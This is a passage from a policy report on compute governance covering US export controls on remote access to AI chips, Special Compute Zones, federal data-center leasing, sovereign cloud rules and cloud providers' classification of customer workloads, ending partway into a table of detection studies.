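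The wording refers to "companies" in the plural, which favors adding their rentals together, and a cautious provider will probably do so. Counting each company separately would let a Chinese group spread a large project over several nominally separate tenants. But adding rentals together hurts small customers. A provider that already rents 750 H100s to Chinese companies has room for seven more, so it might turn away a Chinese-owned accounting firm that wants a single eight-chip server.

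### Chips that change use without moving

A provider can also need a license without buying or shipping anything. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. If a Chinese company takes over a contract for 900 H100s in Osaka, the provider needs a license before it supplies the capacity. Because the rule depends on the customer's ultimate parent, the provider could also need a license if a Chinese investor bought a Japanese customer outright. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers.

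The duty falls on whoever has the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, so suppliers must warn their buyers. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), anyone who ships covered chips without a license must notify the recipient that it needs a license to serve covered companies above the threshold and must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. The supplier must also keep a record of the notice. Both requirements apply even when the chips go to a data center with no Chinese customers.

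Putting American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule. Export controls normally don't cover a foreign product if its share of controlled American content is small enough, but that allowance doesn't apply when a reexporter knows that the chips inside will be put to a prohibited data center use.

### What the exclusions spare

The threshold doesn't affect most commercial customers, because only covered companies count toward it. Small users with Chinese parent companies are also generally unaffected. If the insurer from the earlier examples were Chinese-owned, its 64 H100s would add about 1 million TPP to its provider's total, which could push the total over the threshold only if the provider already had many similar customers.

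However, BIS also interprets its 2023 control on chips "for an entity" as covering some renters, with a different threshold. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS considers chips to be for a covered company if that company is the data center's exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it takes more than 50 percent of total computing capacity. Because the threshold is a share of capacity, a company can meet it at a data center of any size. The table applies both controls to three invented data centers outside the United States, each with one covered customer.

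| H100s at the data center | Rented to the covered company | Aggregate TPP | Share of capacity | Control that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | The 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
| 10,000 | 500 | 7.9 million | 5% | Neither |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | 10% | The November 2026 control |

A small Chinese-owned company is therefore safest renting a small share of a large cloud provider's capacity. If it rents most of a small local data center, it can have a license problem even with far fewer than 758 chips.

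Covered companies of any size can use the exclusion for commercial recommender systems, but the definition is narrow. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes it as requiring a tool to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting what a business offers its users. The definition leaves out any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or that incorporates a model that does. The company using the exclusion must send BIS a report stating the customer's name, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed.

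A Chinese-owned shopping site can rank its products on thousands of chips abroad, as long as the data center provides covered companies with computing for nothing else. The exclusion no longer applies if the site adds a customer service bot or has a model write its product descriptions. It doesn't cover a Chinese carmaker training a driver-assistance system or a Chinese hospital group reading scans. BIS justifies the exclusion by saying that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security, but that could also be said of much other commercial work. The list of excluded uses seems to reflect the business of a few large internet companies more than any general idea of ordinary commerce.

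The rule also doesn't cover computing power rented from data centers in the United States because, as National Law Review points out, chips installed there haven't been exported. As far as this rule is concerned, a Chinese company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka could rent 10,000 in Virginia without one. A defensible reason for the difference is that American authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia and order its owner to cut off a customer. But if the danger is what a Chinese company does with the computing power, that danger is the same wherever the chips are. The new control makes no exception for American companies that run data centers abroad.

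### Checking the customer's customer

BIS has no inspectors in most foreign data centers, so it relies on the companies that sell chips. A seller who wants to show it didn't know about a prohibited use must obtain information about the data center's checks on its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must establish whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS added this requirement to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to the National Law Review.

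These questions go further than the license test, which depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. That is fairly clear for most companies. The checks also cover control, and Holland & Knight suspect that BIS means to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. A German start-up with a Chinese minority shareholder who can veto major decisions would probably not have a Chinese ultimate parent in the usual sense, but it would still have to disclose the arrangement, and a nervous provider might decline to serve it.

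If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use. The seller can overcome the presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships. Without this rule, a seller could protect itself by not asking questions. The presumption gives sellers a reason to ask, but it also penalizes data centers that withhold information for legitimate reasons. For example, a European provider that had promised its customers confidentiality might lose its chip supply for keeping that promise.

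The duties also extend to customers of customers. In its explanation of the rule, BIS counts computing provided to an uncovered company that trains or helps train models for a covered company, or provides models to one. The provider that rents 50,000 chips to the French chatbot firm can therefore ignore them only if the firm doesn't supply models to Chinese companies. If the firm sells a chatbot service to a company in Shanghai, the provider may have to count some, or conceivably all, of that capacity. The law firms' accounts give no method for dividing up chips that serve thousands of customers at once.

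A provider can ask the chatbot firm whether it has Chinese customers, but can't easily verify the answer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centers may have to renegotiate contracts to get the information, and that their customers may have to amend their terms of service. Commercial firms have to reveal part of their customer lists to a supplier, though nobody has to read prompts or open files. Some of those suppliers, such as the large cloud companies, also compete with them.

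Under an "is informed" provision, BIS can also notify a company directly that specified items need a license if they go to a particular person or destination. This lets BIS respond quickly to a suspicious customer without lowering the threshold for everyone else. But a company may follow the published rule correctly and still find that it needs a license.

### Existing customers and the February deadline

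A data center that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies when the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. The rule gave shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules, but it doesn't exempt existing rental contracts.

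This part of the rule has the least clear wording. BIS didn't define "significant volume". WilmerHale think it probably means the threshold of 12 million TPP, which is the natural reading, but an operator at 10 million can't be sure of that. It is also unclear what an operator would violate by carrying on. The main license requirement applies to shipments and transfers, and an operator that bought its chips in 2025 and keeps the same customers may not have made either since the rule took effect. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which would matter a great deal only to an operator that needs newer chips.

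BIS reviews applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licenses, but BIS hasn't published the factors it will consider. The same article notes that the rule doesn't explain what happens if a data center applies in time and has no answer after 90 days. The operator could cut off paying customers unnecessarily, or keep serving them and risk its chip supply. A commercial customer with a Chinese parent faces similar uncertainty and has to decide before February whether to look for another provider.

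### Doubts about authority and the past

Lawyers have also questioned whether BIS has the power to do this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency control exports of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to go further by regulating a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. It points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud access, apparently because the agency thought it needed a change in the law. BIS could reply that the rule formally controls chips and how their holders use them, and that it has long controlled end uses. It is uncertain whether that argument covers cases where the chips don't move and the only change is who logs in.

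More surprisingly, BIS maintains that its 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to covered companies that receive the chips themselves. On this view, a data center built in Malaysia in 2024 mainly to serve one Chinese company may have been illegal from the start. BIS advises companies in that position to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed unnoticed for three years.

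The companies have a fair complaint. BIS had published opinions that treated cloud computing as outside its rules, and it had not clearly said that the 2023 control was an exception. The phrase "for an entity" could cover a data center built for a single tenant, and anyone who planned one around that ambiguity was taking a risk. But companies use the published text and the agency's guidance to decide which category they are in. If BIS can later announce that the category was always larger, even a clearly written exclusion protects them less than it seems to.

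The government may also have been divided over the rule. The press release describes it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS issued it and will administer it. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule of November 2026 also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had tried to regulate computing mainly by country. It would have required a license to export advanced chips to any buyer anywhere unless an exception applied. According to Mondaq, exports to 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, would have needed no individual license. For many other countries, BIS would normally have approved applications until the country reached a cap on total computing power, and it would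 normally have refused applications for the most sensitive countries.

Two arrangements softened these limits for commercial buyers. The low-volume exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, and data center operators could get approval in advance. An American or allied company with "universal" status could build data centers in most of the world without a license for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A company from elsewhere could obtain "national" status for particular locations, up to a set scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that the plan set new security requirements for storing advanced chips.

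The Diffusion Rule dealt with rented computing only indirectly. It controlled the export of weights from some of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers don't release the weights. A cloud provider could be held partly responsible if a customer trained such a model on its machines and exported it illegally. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), providers were therefore supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and apply for a license if necessary. The rescission removed the control on weights, along with the low-volume exception and the approval scheme for data center operators.

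Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule therefore shows how a government planned to spare commercial buyers, but not how well the caps or the approved-operator scheme would have worked.

### From countries to customers

Regulating by customer instead of by country helps many ordinary buyers. Under the old plan, a Polish bank that wanted 5,000 H100s for its own use would have needed 79 million TPP, about three times the low-volume allowance. Because Poland wasn't among the 18 allies, the bank would have needed a license or an approved operator, even though Polish banks weren't under suspicion. Under the November 2026 rule, it needs no license unless its data center also serves covered companies above the threshold.

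The rule increased the burden on other businesses. Under the Diffusion Rule's exception for allies, a German cloud provider could have received chips while answering few questions about its tenants. It must now be able to show its suppliers who its customers are and who owns them, because the new control applies in every foreign country, even allied ones. Chinese-owned businesses that rent computing power abroad lose the most, including those whose work has no military value.

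WilmerHale calls the new threshold notably low and expects more companies to reach it than would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's allowance. The new figure, 12 million, is less than half the old one, 26.9 million, but they limit different things. The old allowance limited how much a buyer could import each year, while the new threshold limits how much capacity a data center can provide to covered companies at one time and sets no limit for other customers. A provider in Norway with 20,000 H100s and no covered customers would have been far above the old allowance but has nothing that counts toward the new threshold.

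Caps on countries were also simpler to administer. Customs officials know where a shipment is going, and a government can count the chips that arrive. A customer test depends on ownership records, intermediaries and answers that providers can't fully check. It restricts fewer innocent buyers if the answers are accurate, but the buyers it targets have a reason to lie.

### The five countries with a location rule

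BIS applied a stricter, location-based rule to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips need a license to enter or move within these countries, whatever their intended use. About 40 other countries already had such a requirement. BIS cited the risk of diversion. A customer test can't detect that someone has trucked a server away and resold it, because the official records still show the original, acceptable customer.

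The requirement doesn't apply when the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier sends BIS monthly reports identifying the parties and the products. An American cloud company can therefore supply its data centers in Singapore without the license for each shipment that a Singaporean or French company there would need. The exemption covers the location rule but not the customer rule, so an American provider in Johor still needs a license to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP.

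With the low-volume exception gone, local companies have no obvious allowance for small purchases of the most capable chips. A Brazilian insurer that wanted to buy eight servers would need a license for their 64 H100s, but the same servers would need none in Portugal. The insurer could avoid this by renting from an American-owned data center in São Paulo. This part of the rule does the least to spare ordinary business, and it seems likely to move customers from local providers to American ones. That advantage may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention recent comments by President Trump about possible limits on American companies' data centers abroad, but it is unclear what policy might follow.

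A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also plans to monitor governments that tolerate evasion, and it threatens measures ranging from import restrictions to less favorable treatment under American export controls. A company in a country that isn't on the list therefore has some reason to care whether its government tolerates evasion.

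BIS treats the United Arab Emirates more leniently. Most shipments there also need a license, but BIS normally approves them, and buyers on a list of approved companies don't need one. The country-based approach thus still applies to some places, and both political relations and diversion risk affect how strict it is.

### Chips sold to China itself

By the time BIS was preparing to restrict renting, it had already made some direct sales to China easier. In January 2026 it began reviewing exports of chips below the limits described earlier, such as the H100, case by case instead of generally presuming that it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the manufacturer can ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also show that the sales won't divert factory capacity from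 chips for American users.

The policy also requires a Chinese buyer to screen its remote users so that it doesn't give access to parties that American rules prohibit, such as certain military users. BIS now asks a data center in Osaka to do much the same.

Chinese companies' purchases and rentals of chips now both depend on a license, and BIS describes the new rule as aligning remote access with its existing controls on shipments. But rented chips are easier to control, because the provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an American license condition is hard to enforce inside China. If BIS approved many sales and refused most rentals, it would be giving up the arrangement it could supervise better. It has barely begun deciding the rental applications, so it is not yet clear whether it will do this.

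### Megaspeed and the pending bills

The best-known case behind the rule still rests mostly on allegations. Megaspeed, the chip buyer mentioned earlier, is under criminal investigation, which does not establish that it broke the law. The Vanguard USA, repeating a report by TechCrunch, added unproven claims that the American government wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted-entity list and that an alleged Chinese spy had links to the company.

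The case still shows why checks on intermediaries are difficult. If the allegations are true, a seller who looked only at the company buying the chips would have learned little about who used them. The November rule would have required the seller to ask for that company's customer records and to treat a failure to provide them as a warning sign. If the allegations are false, suppliers can still avoid a company that does legitimate business, because a presumption of knowledge gives them little reason to wait for a court to decide.

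Congress could remove some of the legal doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over access through the cloud. WilmerHale reported in mid-November that the bill had some bipartisan support but hadn't become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until the bill becomes law, a court ruling on the new control would have to rely on the 2018 statute.

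The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would instead require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. An honest company in a place like Malaysia could then prove that its chips were still there, which could remove some of the blanket suspicion of buyers in such places. Verifying location would not help identify a Chinese company that was renting the chips.

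## Zones that operators choose to enter

A government can also offer something valuable, such as land or a fast permit, to any operator that accepts heavier duties, and leave the rules for other companies unchanged. This would not have worked for the November 2026 rule, because the customers that worried BIS would hardly have volunteered. This approach suits a government that wants its own AI developers to guard their models better. Nobody needs a license and the law forbids nothing new, so this design seems to restrict ordinary business the least.

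### The bargain in Special Compute Zones

The most detailed version is *Special Compute Zones*, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in early 2025. In each zone, the federal government would help companies build training clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest clusters at the time. The Institute based this figure on company plans, which it took to imply clusters of about a million accelerators by 2030. In return, the companies would have to defend their models against the most capable attackers, such as Chinese state hackers.

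The argument for rewarding operators that enter these zones is that the market provides too little security. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model relatively cheaply. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public rather than the developer, so the developer spends less on security than the public would want. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that takes time to secure its systems may fall behind one that doesn't.

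Some invented figures show how the bargain is supposed to help. Suppose strong security delays a developer's next model by four months. If two rivals both accept the delay, neither loses ground. If only one does, it falls four months behind, so each waits for the other. Now suppose a zone saves ten months on permits and power. A developer that enters gains six months overall, and its rival has good reason to follow. In general, a developer enters when:

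benefit of the zone − benefit it could get elsewhere > cost of security − its own gain from security

A developer that can get power quickly in the Gulf states, or from a gas plant on private land, needs a better offer to enter a zone. The Institute for Progress doesn't estimate how long strong security would delay a developer, so it is hard to say how much better the offer would have to be.

Its figures do show why getting power sooner would be worth more than cheap electricity. In 2024, an H100 in a data center cost about $11,250 a year in capital and about $550 in power, so even free electricity would have saved little. But if a million such chips stood idle for a month waiting for power, their owner would waste about $940 million in capital costs.

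### What each side would give

Much of the speed would come from the government's use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense. Manufacturers of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear would have to fill orders for the zones before their other commercial orders. The act also allows loans for power plants, possibly without the usual environmental review, though the Institute for Progress concedes that projects under the act have gone through review so far. The loans would help fund new designs that private lenders consider too uncertain, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal plants.

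The companies would have to meet security standards that the government already uses. One is Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's standard for contractors that state-backed hackers are likely to attack. Another is the High baseline of FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use. The Institute for Progress admits that such standards wouldn't fully protect an AI data center. It therefore proposes that intelligence agencies advise the companies, test their defenses and help screen their staff. Few companies could arrange this help themselves, so some of the requirements would also benefit them.

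The duties would apply to the "builders, operators, and users" of these data centers, so a company that only rented part of a cluster in a zone would also have to meet them. Most commercial services would still be outside the zones, because they tend to run in data centers closer to their customers.

### What Washington has offered so far

President Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), made a similar bargain. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease for frontier AI data centers, defined as those able to train, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched the state of the art. Unlike a threshold in chips, this definition keeps up with the technology, but someone has to judge what the state of the art is. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, the official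 who developed the order explains that it dealt with gigawatt-scale training clusters and that smaller data centers around the country were a separate problem.

Under the lease terms, an operator would have to meet cyber and physical security standards and sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models for national security risks. It would have to report its investors, supply new clean power that matched its consumption hour by hour, and pay all the costs, including market rent. It would also have to offer the government access to its models for national security work. The Institute for Progress thought the security terms were too weak and the clean-power condition was unrealistic.

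One condition was meant to help small businesses. It required operators to plan to offer spare capacity to start-ups on nondiscriminatory terms. But the evaluation agreement covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site. If the start-up from the earlier examples had fine-tuned its open model there, the model would apparently have come under an agreement written with frontier developers in mind.

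President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which replaced it, speeds up permits and drops the clean-power condition, as the Institute for Progress had wanted. It also drops the security terms, which the think tank had wanted to strengthen.

| | Special Compute Zones | Order of January 2025 | Order of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
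| Status | Proposal | Revoked July 2025 | In force |
| Projects | Training clusters of at least 5 GW | Data centers able to train near the state of the art | AI data centers above 100 MW, inference included |
| Main benefits | Permits, finance, priority for equipment | Leases on federal land | Permits, finance, federal land |
| Power | Any source | New clean power | No clean-power condition |
| Protection of models | Required | Required | No general requirement |

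The lower size limit opens the program to more companies. The chatbot firm's 50,000 chips would draw 64 megawatts, or about 80 with cooling and other overheads, so the firm would need to grow by only a quarter to qualify.

### The federal sites in 2026

The Energy Department has made the most progress at two former uranium enrichment plants. At one of them, the Portsmouth site in Ohio, OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease with the developer SB Energy for a 10-gigawatt campus (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). Nvidia will back the financing of the first half. In October, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026) gave a smaller figure of about 8 gigawatts over five years, along with 9.2 gigawatts of new gas power. Construction should take six years, according to *OpenAI joins data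 center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026).

The Paducah site in Kentucky is smaller and less advanced. The investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus there, and the power company NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation. They expect to finish in 2031. When the department announced the project in July 2026, state regulators still had to approve the power agreement. Brookfield was still talking to possible tenants, according to the Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026). The department had also chosen a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In August, Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reported that the department had turned down proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at least for now, to concentrate on completing the leases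 in Ohio and Kentucky.

Developers who build on federal land still have to find power. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026) found that nearly all of 31 candidate sites lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center. The Army therefore requires companies that want to build data centers at nine bases to build generation too (TechRadar, *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*). That generation must restore power within an hour of a grid failure and sustain it for 14 days.

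The Army's condition imposes a real duty in exchange for a benefit, but it protects the power supply, not the models. The Department of Energy's Paducah announcement, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), covers jobs, generation and electricity prices but doesn't mention model security. The leases could still require it, and RAND recommends formal guidelines that would include security responsibilities. If they don't, developers can get the land and permits that the Institute for Progress wanted the government to trade for security without taking on the extra duties. A later security zone would then have to offer them more.

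### Clouds reserved for government work

Governments are also large customers, and their purchasing rules create categories that providers can choose to enter. An agency may allow only certified cloud services to handle its sensitive work, and a provider that wants the business pays for certification. FedRAMP works this way in the United States.

France also considers who owns the provider. Its SecNumCloud certificate sets technical standards and limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent each and 39 percent together, to make it harder for foreign governments to demand the data. French ministries that put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud must use a service with this certificate or an equivalent.

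The European Union has had more trouble agreeing on a common rule. Its cybersecurity agency drafted a certification scheme for cloud services in 2020, but member states argued over whether the highest level should exclude providers subject to foreign law, and the EU had not adopted the scheme by the end of 2025. By then the European Commission was scoring cloud services for sovereignty in its own purchasing and preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act, so this may have changed during 2026.

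These rules depend on how sensitive the data is, not on the amount of computing. A tax authority's small database may need a certified cloud, while a private company can train a frontier model without one. A European retailer can keep using an American provider for its own work.

Some people want such categories to help local companies. *The UK needs its own sovereign cloud infrastructure*, an opinion piece in Data Center Dynamics, calls for Special Compute Zones across Britain to support smaller cloud providers. It uses the American name, but its aim is to make British start-ups less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

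### Developers that stay out

Only a handful of companies could afford to join an American Special Compute Zone, because the minimum size is so large. Even the frontier developer from the earlier examples, with 100,000 chips and 128 megawatts, is about a fortieth of that size.

Those companies could lose a lot by refusing. In the talk *Compute in America*, Datta, who co-wrote the proposal, mentions a transmission line that took about a decade to get approved. If zones cut such waits to two years, a developer that declined would keep its legal freedom but might be unable to keep up. This pressure follows from the design, because a benefit large enough to outweigh the cost of security is also hard to refuse.

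Proponents can reply that a company has no right to a faster permit, and that one that declines to enter the zone can still build under the old rules. That reply is fair when the government creates the benefit, for example by hiring more people to process permits, but much weaker when the benefit leaves someone else worse off.

### Competition for turbines and power

Priority orders for turbines would delay other buyers. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress cited reports that GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030. Suppose a manufacturer makes 20 turbines a year and the government moves an order for 20 to the front of the queue. Every other customer waits a year longer, including a cloud provider that never had a choice about the zone and wanted two turbines for a data center serving banks. Priority for grid connections would have the same effect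 wherever the grid had room for only some of the applicants.

Operators that build their own power plants take less electricity from their neighbors, and the Department of Energy expects Paducah to send surplus power to the regional grid. But plans for the Ohio and Kentucky sites include a total of about 11 gigawatts of gas generation, and the turbines must come from the same few manufacturers that supply everyone else. Large buyers can outbid small ones even without priority orders, but a priority order would go beyond ordinary competition by overriding contracts that other buyers had already signed.

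Proponents answer that government loans could pay for more turbine factories and that power plants outlast the chips they supply. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI chips are useful for about four years and that a gas plant takes up to 20 years to pay for itself, so the plant could later supply other customers. Neither loans nor later customers would be much help to a company that needs a turbine this year.

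### From purchasing rule to market standard

Purchasing rules can affect companies that never sell to the government. Defense contractors must pass CMMC requirements down to subcontractors that handle the same protected information, so a small software company may need a certificate because its customer sells to the Defense Department. Banks and insurers may also start asking for certified clouds, because a certificate saves them some of the work of judging a provider's security.

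Large providers can limit this effect by running separate regions for government customers, as Amazon and Microsoft do in the United States, while their other customers keep the ordinary service. A small provider can rarely afford two systems, so it has to either certify everything and spread the cost over all its customers or give up the government work. A category that was supposed to be optional can therefore favor the largest cloud companies, even when the policymakers who created it want more competition.

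### Local control and public money

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects to the incentives themselves. Its *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* argues that in these zones, where companies get tax breaks in exchange for investment, residents cannot hold the companies to account and rarely see the promised benefits. A companion piece, *Prohibit the Application of Existing Special Economic Zones to Data Center Development*, urges states to exclude data centers from their existing zone laws.

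OpenAI has proposed AI zones with some of these features. According to Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, the company would get faster permits and financial incentives, and local universities would get some computing power. Local governments would get many construction jobs but a low to moderate number of permanent ones.

The tax objection applies only partly to Special Compute Zones, which rely on permits and loans, and the January 2025 order required operators to pay market rent. The objection about accountability is harder to answer. The Institute for Progress favors federal land partly because local control is limited there, and it suggests that the Defense Production Act could let the federal government override local zoning and state environmental rules. A city with size classes like those in St. Louis might then be unable to apply them to the largest data center in the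 area.

Overriding local opposition could also defeat the purpose. In a RAND workshop, 14 participants from government and industry worked through a crisis at a federally approved site and found that lawsuits, local opposition and infrastructure disputes could combine into a security problem. The AI Now Institute's *Investigate and Improve Locally Specific Terms* proposes the opposite approach for places that already have economic zones. Local governments would have full power to approve or reject a data center, and could use it to demand payments or other conditions. This is also an exchange of benefits for duties, but residents would have more say over the terms. However, it would be slower, and speed is the main benefit a compute zone offers.

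### When a condition becomes law

Voluntary standards sometimes become compulsory. American power companies followed reliability standards by choice until 2005, when Congress let federal regulators enforce them. Two years earlier, a blackout had cut off power to about 50 million people in North America. The mandatory standards now include cybersecurity rules that the Institute for Progress cites as a precedent for attaching security conditions to public money.

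A compute zone would make the same step easier for AI. After a few years the government would have a written standard, experienced inspectors and several companies that already complied. Those companies might lobby to extend the duties to rivals that had avoided the expense. Compulsory security may well be justified for clusters of 5 gigawatts, and it would affect very few companies. Ordinary businesses would have more to fear from a lower size limit. Congress could set the limit by statute so that an agency couldn't lower it alone, though a later Congress could still change it.

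So far, the federal government has moved in the other direction, dropping the January 2025 conditions after six months, before the order's target date for starting construction. A developer that had planned its bid around strong security would have seen rivals become eligible for federal land without it. Companies have less reason to spend money on meeting the terms of the next such offer if they doubt those terms will last.

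## Telling customers and workloads apart on a shared cloud

Special Compute Zones would put the most sensitive training in its own buildings, but most AI work runs on clouds where one building serves many customers. A hospital's scan-reading software can use the same type of chip, in the same rack, as an undeclared training run, and the provider can reassign a chip from one to the other within minutes. A category based on hardware would cover both or neither, so categories on a shared cloud have to be based on the customer or the job.

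Training and inference jobs can sometimes share a single chip because they use its computing power and memory so differently, according to *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026). *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center where inference has priority and training runs on whatever capacity is left. This saves money, since chips would otherwise sit idle between customers' requests.

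### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a lot without reading its customers' data. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers about the information they collect.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
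| Billing records | Chips requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | Activity of a chip's cores and memory | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are especially useful because they are hard to falsify and they set an upper limit on the computing a customer can have done. The start-up from the earlier examples, with 1,000 H100s for three weeks, could have performed at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations at 16-bit precision. That is under 2 percent of 10²⁶, so its provider can rule out a frontier training run without measuring anything else. The chatbot firm's 50,000 chips could pass 10²⁶ in 23 days at full speed, so its provider would need to know what the chips were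 doing to rule one out.

The provider can't tell which model is running, what data went into it or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues write that finding out would require looking at the customer's code or data.

It can also be hard to tell which job a measurement belongs to. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for developing language models, found that network switches counted all the traffic in a group of machines together, so another job on six machines inflated the figures for the job under study. That cluster had only one tenant, but on a public cloud the second job could belong to a different company.

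### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to act as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. Providers would take on four roles and are better prepared for some than for others.

As securers, providers protect models and data from theft. The larger ones already protect most customers better than those customers could protect themselves, but that protection wouldn't stop state-backed hackers. As record keepers, providers would record how much computing each customer uses, which ordinary customers would hardly notice. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible because providers already keep such records for billing and fraud detection.

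As verifiers, providers would check who a customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much computing it uses. Heim and colleagues consider all three checks feasible or likely feasible for very large jobs. As enforcers, providers would restrict customers that broke the rules. They can easily close an account, but they can't block a particular model because they don't know which models their customers run. They could also take milder steps, such as asking for an explanation or demanding proof that a developer had notified the government before a large training run.

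Many frontier developers own data centers or have close ties to a large provider, so the company doing the checking may profit from the work it checks. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's use of its own chips like a customer's. That closes the legal loophole, but someone outside the company still has to check the records.

### How to classify a workload

The provider can first list the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time and ignore customers who use anything smaller. It can then separate AI from other work that uses accelerators, such as graphics and scientific simulation. It needs to distinguish training from inference only for the workloads that remain.

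If the size filter were 10,000 linked chips, it would exclude the insurer and the start-up but not the chatbot firm or the frontier developer. Both remaining customers do AI work, so only the last step could keep the chatbot firm out of the strategic category.

Training and inference use hardware differently. In inference, a model passes data forward through its layers to answer a question. In training, the computer also works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Thousands of chips do this in step, so their power use rises and falls together, often about once a second. They exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A chatbot's chips handle requests that arrive at irregular times and send the answers out to users.

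Heim and colleagues propose that large customers declare what they are doing. The provider would compare each declaration with an automatic classification of the workload, and investigate if the two didn't match or the classification was uncertain. This would give honest customers a chance to explain unusual work before anyone accused them of wrongdoing.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Recent experiments have used several kinds of signal. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply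 Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data center. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyzed network traffic on a working cloud platform.

| Study | Data | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
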